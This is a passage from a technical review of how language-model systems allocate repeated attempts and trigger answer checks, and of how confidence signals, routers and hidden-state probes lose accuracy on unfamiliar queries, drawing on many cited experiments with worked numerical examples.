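An operator who uses repeated sampling also has to decide how many attempts each query gets. *Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) presented an early method for learning this from data. Let *s* be the chance that one attempt at a query is right, and suppose a verifier can always pick out a right answer if there is one. After *b* attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵇ, and one more attempt raises that chance by *s*(1 − *s*)ᵇ.

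| Chance that one attempt is right | Gain from the first attempt | Gain from the third | Gain from the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.009 | Almost 0 |
| 30% | 0.300 | 0.147 | 0.008 |
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.016 |

The system gives each attempt to the query that would gain most from it, until the budget runs out. Each further attempt at a query adds less than the last, so this procedure finds the best allocation for the given values of *s*. A small budget goes mostly to easy and medium-difficulty queries, and a large one mostly to hard queries. To estimate *s*, Damani and colleagues trained a predictor that uses only the query, so the system can divide the budget before it generates any answers.

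On mathematics problems, the method matched equal allocation with 25% to 50% fewer attempts once the average budget reached eight attempts per query. That test counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect verifier. A deployed system would have to find the right attempt with a real check. In a test on ordinary chat requests, where a trained scoring model chose among the responses, the method reduced attempts by only 0% to 10%.

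In the programming test, the model never solved half of the problems, and small errors in the predictions for these problems wasted many attempts. If the predictor gives an impossible problem a 1% chance of success, the formula values an eleventh attempt at 0.009. For a problem with a true 50% chance, the value is 0.0005, so the system keeps assigning attempts to the impossible problem instead. At large budgets, this version did worse than giving every problem the same number of attempts. A version that grouped queries with similar predictions and gave every query in a group the same budget avoided the loss.

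Damani and colleagues also tested a trigger that chose between two ways of answering, one of which needed more compute. They tested it on a choice between a smaller and a larger model, Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B, and on a choice between ordinary generation and a search procedure that needed ten times as much compute. The trigger matched the quality of the more demanding option while using it for only 50% to 75% of queries. In some cases it did better than using that option for every query, because the less demanding option sometimes gave the better response. Using a larger model for every query is therefore not always the best alternative to selective checking, since the operator can use that model selectively too.

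Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, allocates attempts without a trained predictor. Every question first gets two attempts. The method stops sampling questions whose two answers agree and divides the remaining attempts equally among the others. It then selects the most common answer to each question. With 100 questions and an average budget of four attempts each, the first round uses 200 of the 400 attempts. If 40 questions produce disagreements, each of them gets five more.

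Across five open models and five benchmarks, selective checking raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points over giving every question four attempts. The advantage shrank as the budget grew and was gone at 16 attempts per question, when most questions already had enough attempts. On the two largest models, sampling answers to each question until they agreed well enough did slightly better than selective checking.

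On MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty, the gains were largest below the top level. The two smallest models gained most at level 2 (3.4 and 2.6 points), and a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B, gained most at level 4 (2.4 points). All three used the most attempts at level 5 but gained only 0.8 to 1.5 points there. The hard but solvable questions are thus at higher levels for stronger models.

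Without a verifier, extra attempts can lower accuracy. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 40% of the time, a majority vote over three attempts is right 35% of the time, and a vote over five is right 32% of the time. If the model is right 60% of the time, these figures rise to 65% and 68%. Voting favors the answer the model gives most often. When wrong answers are spread over many options, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, provided it gets more than any single wrong answer.

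In Nguyen's results, seeing how a model's attempts at a question turned out was also more useful for dividing the budget than knowing that the question was difficult in general. Two of the benchmarks label each question with its difficulty. When the system divided the budget by these labels, 14.1% of the questions that the model could solve got too few attempts. When it used disagreement between two attempts instead, the figure was 10.0%. For three of the five models, dividing the budget by the model's own rating of each question as easy or hard gave lower average accuracy than dividing it equally.

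### Checking only where attempts disagree

Disagreement can also trigger a more elaborate check than further voting. *Derailer-Rerailer* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) samples a few answers to each question, with five giving the best balance of accuracy and computation. If they all agree, the system returns that answer. If they differ, it rebuilds the solution one step at a time. For each step, the model writes two candidates and compares them twice, reversing their order the second time to offset any position bias. If the same candidate wins both comparisons, the system continues from that one. Otherwise, it continues from both. At the end, it keeps the solution whose steps did best in the comparisons.

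Wan and colleagues tested three models on mathematical, symbolic and commonsense reasoning. The table gives accuracy across all tasks, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets.

| Model | One attempt, no check | Check on every question | Check only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7% (108) | 80.0% (1,458) | 82.1% (592) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.0% (132) | 66.3% (1,652) | 68.1% (648) |
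| GPT-4o-mini | 58.5% (121) | 65.8% (1,539) | 68.1% (639) |

Selective checking was about two points more accurate than checking everything and used about 60% fewer tokens. Wan and colleagues also used the same trigger to decide when to run three other methods, including plain repeated sampling with a vote. This cut token use by 53% to 62% but lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The token saving therefore looks general, but accuracy improved with only one kind of check.

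The size of the saving is less certain. Wan and colleagues report that about half of the questions passed the agreement test. If the other half got a check that uses 1,458 tokens on average, the check alone would use 729 tokens per question, averaged over all questions. That is more than the reported total of 592 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The pass rate may have been higher on some tasks, or the questions that failed may have needed less work than average.

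This trigger lets through any wrong answer that the model gives consistently. Wan and colleagues knowingly accept this because, they argue, more computation by the same model can't fix such errors. That is a sound reason to skip a self-check, but a weaker one to skip a search or an expert review.

### A longer first attempt

These experiments mainly compare selective checking with no checks or with checks on everything. Dip and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, letting the model write for longer before it answers. In their system, SEVRA, Qwen3-4B first attempts each problem with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A small trained trigger then predicts whether the self-review described earlier would turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the system runs the review only if so. Dip and colleagues trained the trigger on 2,000 mathematics problems and kept its threshold fixed in the later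 tests. The alternative raises the first limit to 8,192 tokens and runs no check.

| Benchmark and policy | Accuracy | Answers checked | Tokens per question | Harmful flips, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MATH500** | | | | |
| Short first attempt | 59.0% | None | 4,313 | – |
| Short attempt, check everything | 75.5% | 100% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| Short attempt, check selectively | 76.3% | 48% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
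| Long first attempt | 76.0% | None | 5,124 | – |
| **GSM8K** | | | | |
| Short first attempt | 93.4% | None | 1,180 | – |
| Short attempt, check everything | 93.4% | 100% | 2,932 | 1.3% |
| Short attempt, check selectively | 94.5% | 3% | 1,335 | 0% |
| Long first attempt | 94.5% | None | 1,157 | – |
| **CommonsenseQA** | | | | |
| Short first attempt | 76.5% | None | 2,234 | – |
| Short attempt, check everything | 72.3% | 100% | 4,794 | 5.9% |
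| Most common of five answers | 78.4% | – | 11,343 | 1.6% |

On both mathematics benchmarks, selective checking was at least as accurate as checking everything and used fewer tokens. On MATH500, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the fall in harmful flips was too large to be due to chance. On GSM8K, the gain in accuracy was also statistically significant.

The longer first attempt was about as accurate as selective checking and used even fewer tokens, 28% fewer on MATH500 and 13% fewer on GSM8K. On GSM8K it also used slightly fewer tokens than the short attempt, because when the short attempt ran out of space, a further call was often needed to extract an answer.

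Most of the benefit of selective checking on MATH500 came from unfinished attempts. The model hit its limit on 45% of the problems, and checking raised accuracy on those from 12% to 49%. It raised accuracy on the finished attempts only from 98.2% to 98.9%, so unfinished attempts account for about 98% of the net gain. Self-review helped mainly by giving the model a second chance to finish, which a higher limit also does without making the model reread its first attempt.

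Further tests with different limits fit this explanation. Accuracy on MATH500 was 59% with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 68% with 6,144 and 76% with 8,192. Average token use rose by only 19% over that range, because many attempts finished well below the limit. Even at 8,192 tokens, 23% of the attempts reached the limit, so a higher one might have raised accuracy further.

This is direct evidence against premise 3, but it comes from one small model with a tight limit. Much of the apparent value of the checks comes from a poorly set limit on the first attempt. Dip and colleagues advise operators to tune that limit before adding selective checks. They consider checks useful when an operator needs a record of what the system tested, a cap on retries or few harmful flips. They did not test a long first attempt followed by selective checks, which would show whether checks still help once the first limit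 is set well.

Difficulty was a poor trigger for checking in the same experiment. On MATH500, a rule based on a rough estimate of each problem's difficulty flagged 91% of the answers for checking and reached 74.9% accuracy, slightly below the accuracy from checking everything. A simple formula that relied partly on run data, such as whether the attempt had hit its limit, flagged 45% and reached 75.9%.

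The results also provide measured values for the break-even rule. Always checking raised accuracy on MATH500 by 16.5 points even though it flipped 2.2% of answers from right to wrong, so it must have fixed 18.7% of all answers. Since 41% of the drafts were wrong, the fix rate (the share of wrong drafts corrected) was 46%. The table repeats the calculation for all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Drafts that were wrong | Fix rate | Flip rate | Break-even point |
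|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 41% | 46% | 4% | 8% |
| GSM8K | 7% | 19% | 1% | 7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 24% | 8% | 8% | 51% |

On GSM8K, checking every answer left accuracy unchanged because the average draft was exactly at the break-even point. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the review made about 73 of 1,221 answers wrong that had been right, and corrected about 22. A trigger could improve accuracy there only if it selected answers that were more likely wrong than right. Taking the most common of five answers did help on that benchmark, but it used about five times as many tokens as one attempt.

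### One threshold for every kind of query

A trigger usually compares a single score with a single threshold. One problem with this is that the break-even points above differ between kinds of query. In a deployment that handles both mathematics and everyday questions, a draft with a 30% chance of being wrong should get a self-review if it answers a competition problem but go out unchanged if it answers a commonsense question. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of error would need two thresholds, because self-review works much better on competition problems than on commonsense questions.

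A second problem is that outputs with the same score can have different chances of error. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, studied this with strong checks, such as unit tests, and a budget too small to check every output. The system divided each output's uncertainty score, which was based on token probabilities, by the estimated cost of checking that output. One policy flagged the outputs with the highest ratios overall. The other divided the outputs into four groups by estimated cost and flagged the same share of each group, so each group had its own threshold.

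Yang measured the hit rate, the share of checked outputs that were wrong. The table gives results for a 10% budget on two benchmarks, MBPP for programming and MATH for mathematics.

| Task and model | Random choice | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3-8B | 55.1% | 63.6% | 67.1% | +3.4 |
| Code, LLaMA3-8B | 63.0% | 71.2% | 88.2% | +17.0 |
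| Code, GPT-4o-mini | 51.3% | 51.1% | 59.2% | +8.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 24.2% | 52.4% | 32.2% | −20.2 |
| Mathematics, LLaMA3-8B | 60.5% | 84.8% | 79.9% | −4.9 |

For programs written by GPT-4o-mini, the single threshold did no better than random choice, but separate thresholds on the same score did better. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, using separate thresholds removed most of the single threshold's advantage over random choice. That loss shrank as the budget grew, and at a budget of 50% separate thresholds did 2 points better than the single threshold.

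The programs by Qwen3-8B show how a single threshold can misplace checks. In the most expensive quarter, 71% of the programs were wrong, but the score only weakly predicted which ones. With a budget to check 20% of the programs, the single threshold selected 15% of that quarter and 31% of the least expensive quarter, where only 42% were wrong. Separate thresholds selected about 19% of each.

Separate thresholds can also make results worse, because they spread checks evenly across groups. A group with many errors that the score can find then gets fewer checks than it would under a single threshold. This probably explains the loss on mathematics, where Yang found that how well the score worked differed less, and less regularly, between groups. Grouping by cost was the only division tested that improved on a single threshold, and random groups made the results worse.

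A higher hit rate need not mean that the system finds more errors. Yang's figures for the Qwen3-8B programs at a 20% budget imply that both policies found about 64 wrong programs among 500. The single threshold used about 107 checks and the separate thresholds used about 101, so the benefit was about six fewer checks. The hit rate also doesn't measure how many errors the system would repair after checking.

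Yang tried to improve the single policy by adjusting the weights in its score as results came in, but this did not reliably beat a fixed threshold. A combined rule worked better. It uses part of the data to compare the two policies, and sets separate thresholds only if they do at least as well there as a single one and the groups differ enough in error rate and in the quality of the score. With a 20% budget, this rule had a hit rate of 80.4% on LLaMA3-8B's programs, compared with 68.6% for a single threshold and 83.7% for separate ones. On mathematics with Qwen3-8B, its hit rate was 38.5%, about the same as for a single threshold and well above the 30.8% for separate ones.

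The break-even rule differs from both of these policies in that each group's threshold should lie at the score where the chance of error reaches that group's break-even point. Some groups would then get many checks and others almost none. A single threshold is right only if a given score means the same chance of error in every group, and if checks cost the same and work equally well across groups. An operator can test the first condition by running strong checks on a random sample of answers with similar scores from each group. The samples have to be fairly large. If 17 of 100 sampled answers are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 25%, which is too wide a range to show whether a check with a break-even point of 17% is worth running.

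## How triggers fail unnoticed on unfamiliar inputs

Developers tune a trigger on queries whose right answers they know. The queries change after launch, for example when the company releases a new product, a different group of customers arrives, or users ask things nobody planned for. Premise 4 is that the trigger keeps working on such inputs. In most experiments that test this, the trigger gets worse, and the figures operators usually watch may hardly change.

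### One thousand answers after a shift

In the earlier example, the trigger flagged 200 of 1,000 answers and caught 70 of the 100 wrong ones. Suppose the queries change and the model gets 300 of 1,000 wrong. The trigger still flags 200 answers, but only 60 of them are wrong. The check corrects half of those 60 and makes a tenth of the 140 right ones wrong, which leaves 300 − 30 + 14 = 284 errors.

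The last column of the table shows what would have happened if the trigger had still flagged 70% of wrong answers and 14% of right ones.

| | Before the shift | After the shift | After the shift, if the trigger still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before checks | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Answers flagged | 200 | 200 | 311 |
| Wrong answers among those flagged | 70 | 60 | 210 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 35% | 30% | 68% |
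| Miss rate | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Errors released | 78 | 284 | 205 |

An operator normally sees how many answers the trigger flags and what the checks find among them. The number flagged has not changed. The share found wrong has dropped by five points, but more than a quarter of the time, two samples of 200 answers from an unchanged system would differ by at least that much. The operator could even take the drop as a sign that the model had improved. The miss rate has risen from 30% to 80%, but nobody can see this without checking unflagged answers, which the system releases unchecked.

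After the shift, the trigger does no better than chance, because 200 answers picked at random would also include about 60 wrong ones. A working trigger would have flagged 300 answers, and two thirds of them would have been wrong. Both changes would have alarmed the operator. A steady flag rate is therefore a bad sign when the queries have become harder. Some systems fix the flag rate by design, for example by always checking the riskiest 20% of answers, so the operator loses even this clue.

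The failed trigger caused only part of the rise in errors. A working trigger would still have left 205 errors, because the model got worse and the check corrects only half of the wrong answers it receives. The trigger's failure added the other 79.

### Wrongly confident acceptance and needless escalation

A shift in the inputs can make wrong answers look safe to the trigger, so the system releases drafts it should have checked. It can also make right answers look doubtful, so the system checks drafts that were fine. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, call these errors overconfident acceptance and underconfident deferral.

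Operators tend to notice needless escalation because every extra check uses tokens, waiting time or a reviewer's hours. If the trigger in the example flagged 500 answers instead of 200, the bill for checks would be two and a half times as large, and somebody would soon ask why. The 300 needless checks would also turn about 30 right answers into wrong ones. Confidently accepting a wrong answer costs the operator nothing at the time and may even lower the bill. The harm falls on the user who relies on the answer, and the operator learns of the error only if that user notices it and complains.

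Mitra and colleagues tested a confidence trigger on image classifiers. A small network answered when its confidence was at least 0.7 and otherwise passed the image to a larger network. The researchers then degraded the images frame by frame with effects such as blur, snow and noise. On a benchmark with ten classes, accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%. The share of images sent to the larger network also fell, from 51% to between 34% and 39%, and predictions changed less often from one frame to the next. An operator who tracked compute use and prediction stability would have seen both improve while accuracy fell.

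Noise caused two different failures. With mild noise on the ten-class benchmark, the larger network was still right on 84% of images, against 67% for the small one. But the small network's confidence no longer indicated which images needed the larger network, so the system lost about 19 points of accuracy that a better trigger could have recovered. On a benchmark with 100 classes, severe noise pushed both networks' accuracy below 10%, so no trigger could have helped, and the system needed a stronger check. Language models read text rather than pixels, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how large the effect would be in a chatbot.

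### Probes far from their training data

In the broadest test on language models, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) built a framework called ProbeDrift and used it to train more than 2,000 probes of hidden states (*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*).

They score a probe by its prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). The calculation starts with all the answers, rejects the one that the probe rates most doubtful, then the next, and records the average quality of the remaining answers at each step. The area under the resulting curve is large if the probe puts bad answers first. The ratio places this area between those for a random order and a perfect one:

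PRR = (area for the probe − area for a random order) / (area for a perfect order − area for a random order).

A perfect signal has a ratio of 1, a random one has a ratio of 0, and one that tends to reject good answers first falls below 0. For example, if two of four answers are wrong, the average quality of the remaining answers, added up over the steps with zero, one, two and three answers rejected, is 3.17 for a perfect order and 2 for a random one. A probe that rejects a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one gets 2.67. That is 0.67 above random, compared with 1.17 for the perfect order, so the probe's ratio is 0.67 / 1.17, or 0.57. Unlike AUROC, the ratio works when quality is a matter of degree, as it is for summaries.

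Stacey and colleagues kept the test questions fixed and made the training data less similar to them in steps. They trained each probe on 1,800 examples. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on three short-answer datasets.

| Signal | Trained on the tested dataset | Trained on many datasets, but not the tested one | Trained on one other dataset, same task | Trained on several datasets, different task | Trained on one dataset, different task |
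|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Simple probe, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Two-layer probe that uses attention patterns | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Probability of the whole answer, no training | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Two of the probes scored 0.63 on familiar data. After the largest shift, one scored about half that, and the other ranked answers worse than chance. A developer could not have told from the results on familiar data which one to deploy. On long answers, the best probe scored only 0.32 on familiar data, and after a shift every trained method for this model scored between −0.08 and 0.12.

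The untrained signal's result in the last row could not have changed, because the test questions stay the same and the signal learns nothing from the training data. The row therefore does not show how the signal would cope with new kinds of query. Its performance does depend on the task, since it scored −0.01 on the datasets with long answers. Because the test questions are fixed, harder questions cannot explain the trained probes' decline.

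Some design choices matter only on unfamiliar data, so a developer who tests only on familiar data can miss their effect. In a smaller comparison across two models, a probe that averaged the hidden states over the whole answer scored 0.58 on familiar data, and one that used only the last token scored 0.57. When the probes were trained on a different task from the one they were tested on, they scored 0.25 and 0.09, respectively.

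The drop in a probe's score also depends on how the researchers grade the answers. The table uses an automatic measure of factual consistency. When a language model graded the answers instead, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.68 on familiar data to between 0.31 and 0.55 after a shift, which is a smaller drop than in the table but still substantial. The tested models have only 8 and 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

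Earlier papers reached different conclusions about whether probes still work when the data shifts, partly because their tests differed so much. Stacey and colleagues surveyed these papers and found that 54% tested only one type of shift, 46% left out a strong untrained baseline, and no two used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets. An operator who reads that a probe "generalises" should therefore check how much its test data differed from its training data.

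### Truth has different directions in different tasks

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further a state lies along that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the answer being right. If a model represented correctness the same way in every task, a probe trained on trivia would have the same direction as one trained on arithmetic. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, using seven datasets and three models of up to 8 billion parameters.

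They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs scored below 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so the title's word "orthogonal" is too strong for some pairs. Probes tended to work better on each other's tasks when their directions were closer, with a correlation of 0.59. Probes for general factual questions transferred to one another, and the directions for two of those datasets had a similarity above 0.7. Probes for biology and mathematics did not transfer well.

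More varied training data did not solve the problem. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, it performed well below a probe trained specifically for the seventh. Even the best weighted combination of the six tasks' individual probe directions fell short. When they added the seventh task to the training mix, the probe came close to the specialised one. Fixing the problem therefore takes labelled answers to the new kind of query, which an operator does not have when such queries first arrive.

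Hidden states still contain information about correctness after a shift. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could still do well when trained and tested on the same dataset. But the relation between the hidden states and correctness changes, so a probe fitted to the old relation predicts correctness poorly from the new states.

In the worst case, a probe ranks unfamiliar inputs almost exactly backwards. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From the fourth layer of Llama-3.1-8B onwards, these probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they almost always rated true statements as less likely to be true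 than false ones. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. The early layers apparently reflect a sentence's form more than its truth.

The statements were ready-made, so the experiment does not directly measure how well a probe judges a model's own answers. It does show how a trigger can add errors. If 300 of 1,000 answers were wrong and an inverted trigger flagged 200 right ones, the check in the example would correct no errors and make 20 right answers wrong, raising the total to 320 errors.

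Tests on program code can separate the effect of unfamiliar training data from the effect of a harder test. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models write programs and then judge each one with a single "Yes" or "No". They trained probes to predict whether that verdict was right, which would let a system run real tests only where the verdict looked doubtful. On the algorithmic puzzles in LiveCodeBench, the probes had an AUROC of 0.70 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 0.83 for gpt-oss-20b. On BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks using software libraries, both fell to 0.48.

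The shift does not explain all of that loss, because even probes trained on BigCodeBench reached only 0.64 and 0.51 on it. For gpt-oss-20b, most of the fall therefore comes from the new test and little from training on a different benchmark. Signals that need no training can also get worse when the queries change. Qwen3-Coder's confidence in its own verdict had an AUROC of 0.67 on LiveCodeBench but 0.55 on BigCodeBench.

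Probes that predicted whether the program itself was correct transferred better. After training on LiveCodeBench, they scored 0.66 and 0.58 on BigCodeBench, against 0.69 and 0.65 for probes trained there. Campos and colleagues attribute this largely to the probes' ability to recognise problems that the model tends to fail. In a separate test where the programming language changed, the methods ranked different programs for the same problem with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64. Such a probe can help choose which problems should get tests, but it is little help in choosing which of several programs to keep.

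### A router that had learned little beyond the majority class

A trigger can also fail on unfamiliar inputs because it never worked on familiar ones. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) trained routers to send each query to the cheapest of four Gemma 4 models that could answer it well. Like a trigger for checks, a router predicts which queries need more effort.

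The routers were trained on 12,000 everyday instructions. For 79.3% of these queries, the correct label was the smallest model. On 3,000 more instructions of the same kind, three versions of the router chose the right model between 79.3% and 79.4% of the time. Always choosing the smallest model would also score 79.3%. To check whether the routers had learned anything from the queries, Garg and Sagtani replaced the query features with random numbers, and then tried shuffling the training labels. Neither change lowered the score.

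On medical examination questions, accuracy fell from 79% to 39%. This could happen with almost no change in the router's behaviour, because the smallest model gave a fully satisfactory answer to only 38% of the medical questions, and a router that nearly always chooses that model can't score much higher. When asked which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy needs, the smallest model answered "Rickets", the disease the supplement prevents. The two largest models answered correctly.

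Garg and Sagtani count 621 hard queries that the router sent to too small a model, and one that it sent to too large a model. They do not say which test these errors come from, but 79.3% accuracy on the 3,000 familiar queries would produce almost exactly 622 errors. If the errors do come from that test, the router was already misrouting nearly every hard query in the familiar data, and the medical questions just contained more hard queries. Monitoring costs would not have revealed the problem, since the smallest model is also the cheapest.

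Accuracy is a poor way to judge a trigger for the same reason. In the original example of 1,000 answers, the trigger wrongly flagged 130 right answers and missed 30 wrong ones, so it classified 84% of the answers correctly. A developer who chose by accuracy would prefer a trigger that never fires, which would classify 90% correctly but miss every wrong answer.

Giving each class equal weight in training made the router choose larger models more often. Its overall accuracy dropped to 42%, but it now correctly identified 9% to 55% of the queries belonging to each of the three larger models. Garg and Sagtani take this as evidence that the task is learnable, but the evidence is weak, because the average success rate across the four classes was 31%, compared with 25% for guessing.

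The labels were also noisy, because a language model judged the answers and a length limit cut off 57% of the responses to the medical questions. But the gap between the models was also large by a stricter measure, which compared the chosen options with the answer key. By that measure, the smallest model got 43% of the medical questions right and the largest got 83%.

Developers can miss this kind of weakness if they split their data at random, because the training and test sets then contain the same kinds of query. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured how much this matters for the simple decision of which single model to use for every request. With a random split, the model that looked safest on the training data gave harmful responses 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points more often than the model that was safest on the test data. When the test requests came from whole categories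 left out of training, the gap was 4.5 to 11.3 points. These figures are for the choice of one fixed model, not the errors of a router, but they still show why a test for premise 4 has to hold out whole categories.

### Signals that carried over better

Some results are more favourable. In *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026), a small network uses an open model's prefill activations, the hidden states computed while the model reads a query and before it writes anything, to predict whether each of nine models would answer correctly. The nine include closed models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose hidden states outsiders cannot see.

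Varshney and colleagues trained the router on science and mathematics questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro and tested it on humanities and social sciences questions. The models it chose were right 88.2% of the time, only 0.7 points below the result when it was trained on all subjects. When they removed a much harder benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, from the training data and tested the router on it, accuracy fell from 44.3% to 32.9%.

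The small loss across subjects is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the questions came from one benchmark with one format, and a poor prediction does little harm when most of the available models can answer the question. Two routers that used only the text of the query lost even less, about 0.4 points each, although they were less accurate overall.

The harder test, on an unfamiliar and very hard benchmark, is more informative about novel queries. The router's predictions from prefill activations still had some value there, with an average AUROC of 0.64, while no text-based router exceeded 0.56. Its AUROC was much higher, at 0.88, on the familiar mixture of benchmarks, but part of that probably came from telling easy benchmarks apart from very hard ones.

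Better training can also make a probe less dependent on one dataset. An ordinary probe may learn that wrong answers in its training set tend to be longer or have a certain style. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, remove this shortcut by appending the word "True" or "False" to each answer and training the probe to predict whether the word fits. Right and wrong answers appear equally often with each word, so neither the answer's length and style nor the appended word alone predicts whether the word fits. To succeed, the probe must combine the word with the model's internal assessment of the answer.

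The table shows the AUROC of both kinds of probe, trained only on TriviaQA. HaluEval and PopQA are other sets of factual questions, and PopQA includes many about obscure subjects.

| Model and probe | TriviaQA (familiar) | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, with appended words | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
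| Llama 3.2 3B, with appended words | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, with appended words | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The new probes did better in five of the six tests on unfamiliar datasets. But for two of the three models, the ordinary probe did better on familiar data, so a developer who chose by those results would have picked the probe that transfers worse. The two kinds of probe also read the hidden states at different places in the text, which may explain part of the difference. All three datasets ask for facts, and Azizian and colleagues had found that probes already transfer best between such tasks. It is still unknown whether the method would help a probe trained on trivia work on mathematics.

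Another approach is to rely less on a trained probe for queries far from its training data, where it is expected to fail. Stacey and colleagues measured each query's Mahalanobis distance from the training examples. They relied mainly on the probe for nearby queries and increasingly on an untrained signal, the probability the model assigned to its answer, for distant ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on short answers, this combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and never fell below the untrained signal's 0.57. It didn't help on long answers, because the untrained signal was no better than chance. The method also depends on detecting that a query is novel, and distance measures often miss subtle differences.

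### Errors the model repeats with confidence

Retraining can repair a probe that no longer tracks correctness, but it does much less for a signal that relies on the model's uncertainty when the model has none. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what they call self-consistent errors. After a model answered a question incorrectly, they sampled 15 more answers and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the first.

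The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ.

| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
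| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost by definition, since self-consistent errors are those on which all samples agree. The losses in the other rows are more informative because those signals do not depend on resampling. Even hidden states were less effective at separating self-consistent errors from right answers than at separating other errors from right answers.

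Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models from 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Upgrading to a better model can therefore reduce the share of errors that a trigger based on disagreement catches, even if fewer errors get through in total. Suppose a model makes 200 errors, 40 of them self-consistent, and the trigger catches none of those 40 but 80% of the rest. It misses 72 errors, or 36%. If a better model makes 80 errors, of which 40 are still self-consistent, the same trigger misses 48, or 60%.

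A second model offers some help, since Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is much less than the 60% overlap between wrong answers in the earlier multiple-choice results, but the figures aren't directly comparable because a free-text question allows many wrong answers and the 9.6% excludes cases where the larger model was right, wavered or made a different mistake. The method in the table's last row uses this independence by feeding the draft to a second model and putting another probe on that model's hidden states. An operator can do this without access to the drafting model's hidden states, but the second model's probe still needs labelled answers.

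A model can be confidently wrong even when it has the relevant knowledge. *HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations on questions where the model had that knowledge and found that between 9% and 43% of them came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and how certainty was measured. Many right answers came with low certainty, so a stricter threshold would flag those too.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) separate errors that a model could correct from those it could not. They asked each question again in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings. They called the original error a semantic illusion if any version produced the right answer, and a confabulation if every version produced a confident wrong answer. A third group contained questions that the model never answered correctly but admitted uncertainty about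 at least once.

In a re-evaluation of 14 recent methods on two models, detectors gave higher scores to openly unsure answers than to either kind of confident error. A detector can therefore get a good AUROC by flagging answers that already warn the user. Confabulations were the hardest errors to detect and also the hardest to correct, even with outside information. Even if a trigger caught one, the check that followed would have to be strong enough to correct it.

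The labels depend on how many paraphrases of each question the researchers tried. Another paraphrase can show that the model could answer after all, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit. In practice, the labels settled after about ten paraphrases.

Kim and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models become more willing to admit uncertainty. The remaining errors will then mostly be confident ones, which give signals based on the answer's wording the least to detect. For confabulations, the model's internal signals were more informative than signals from its output. But internal signals lose accuracy when the task changes, and operators of closed models cannot read them.

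## How to find out that a trigger has stopped working

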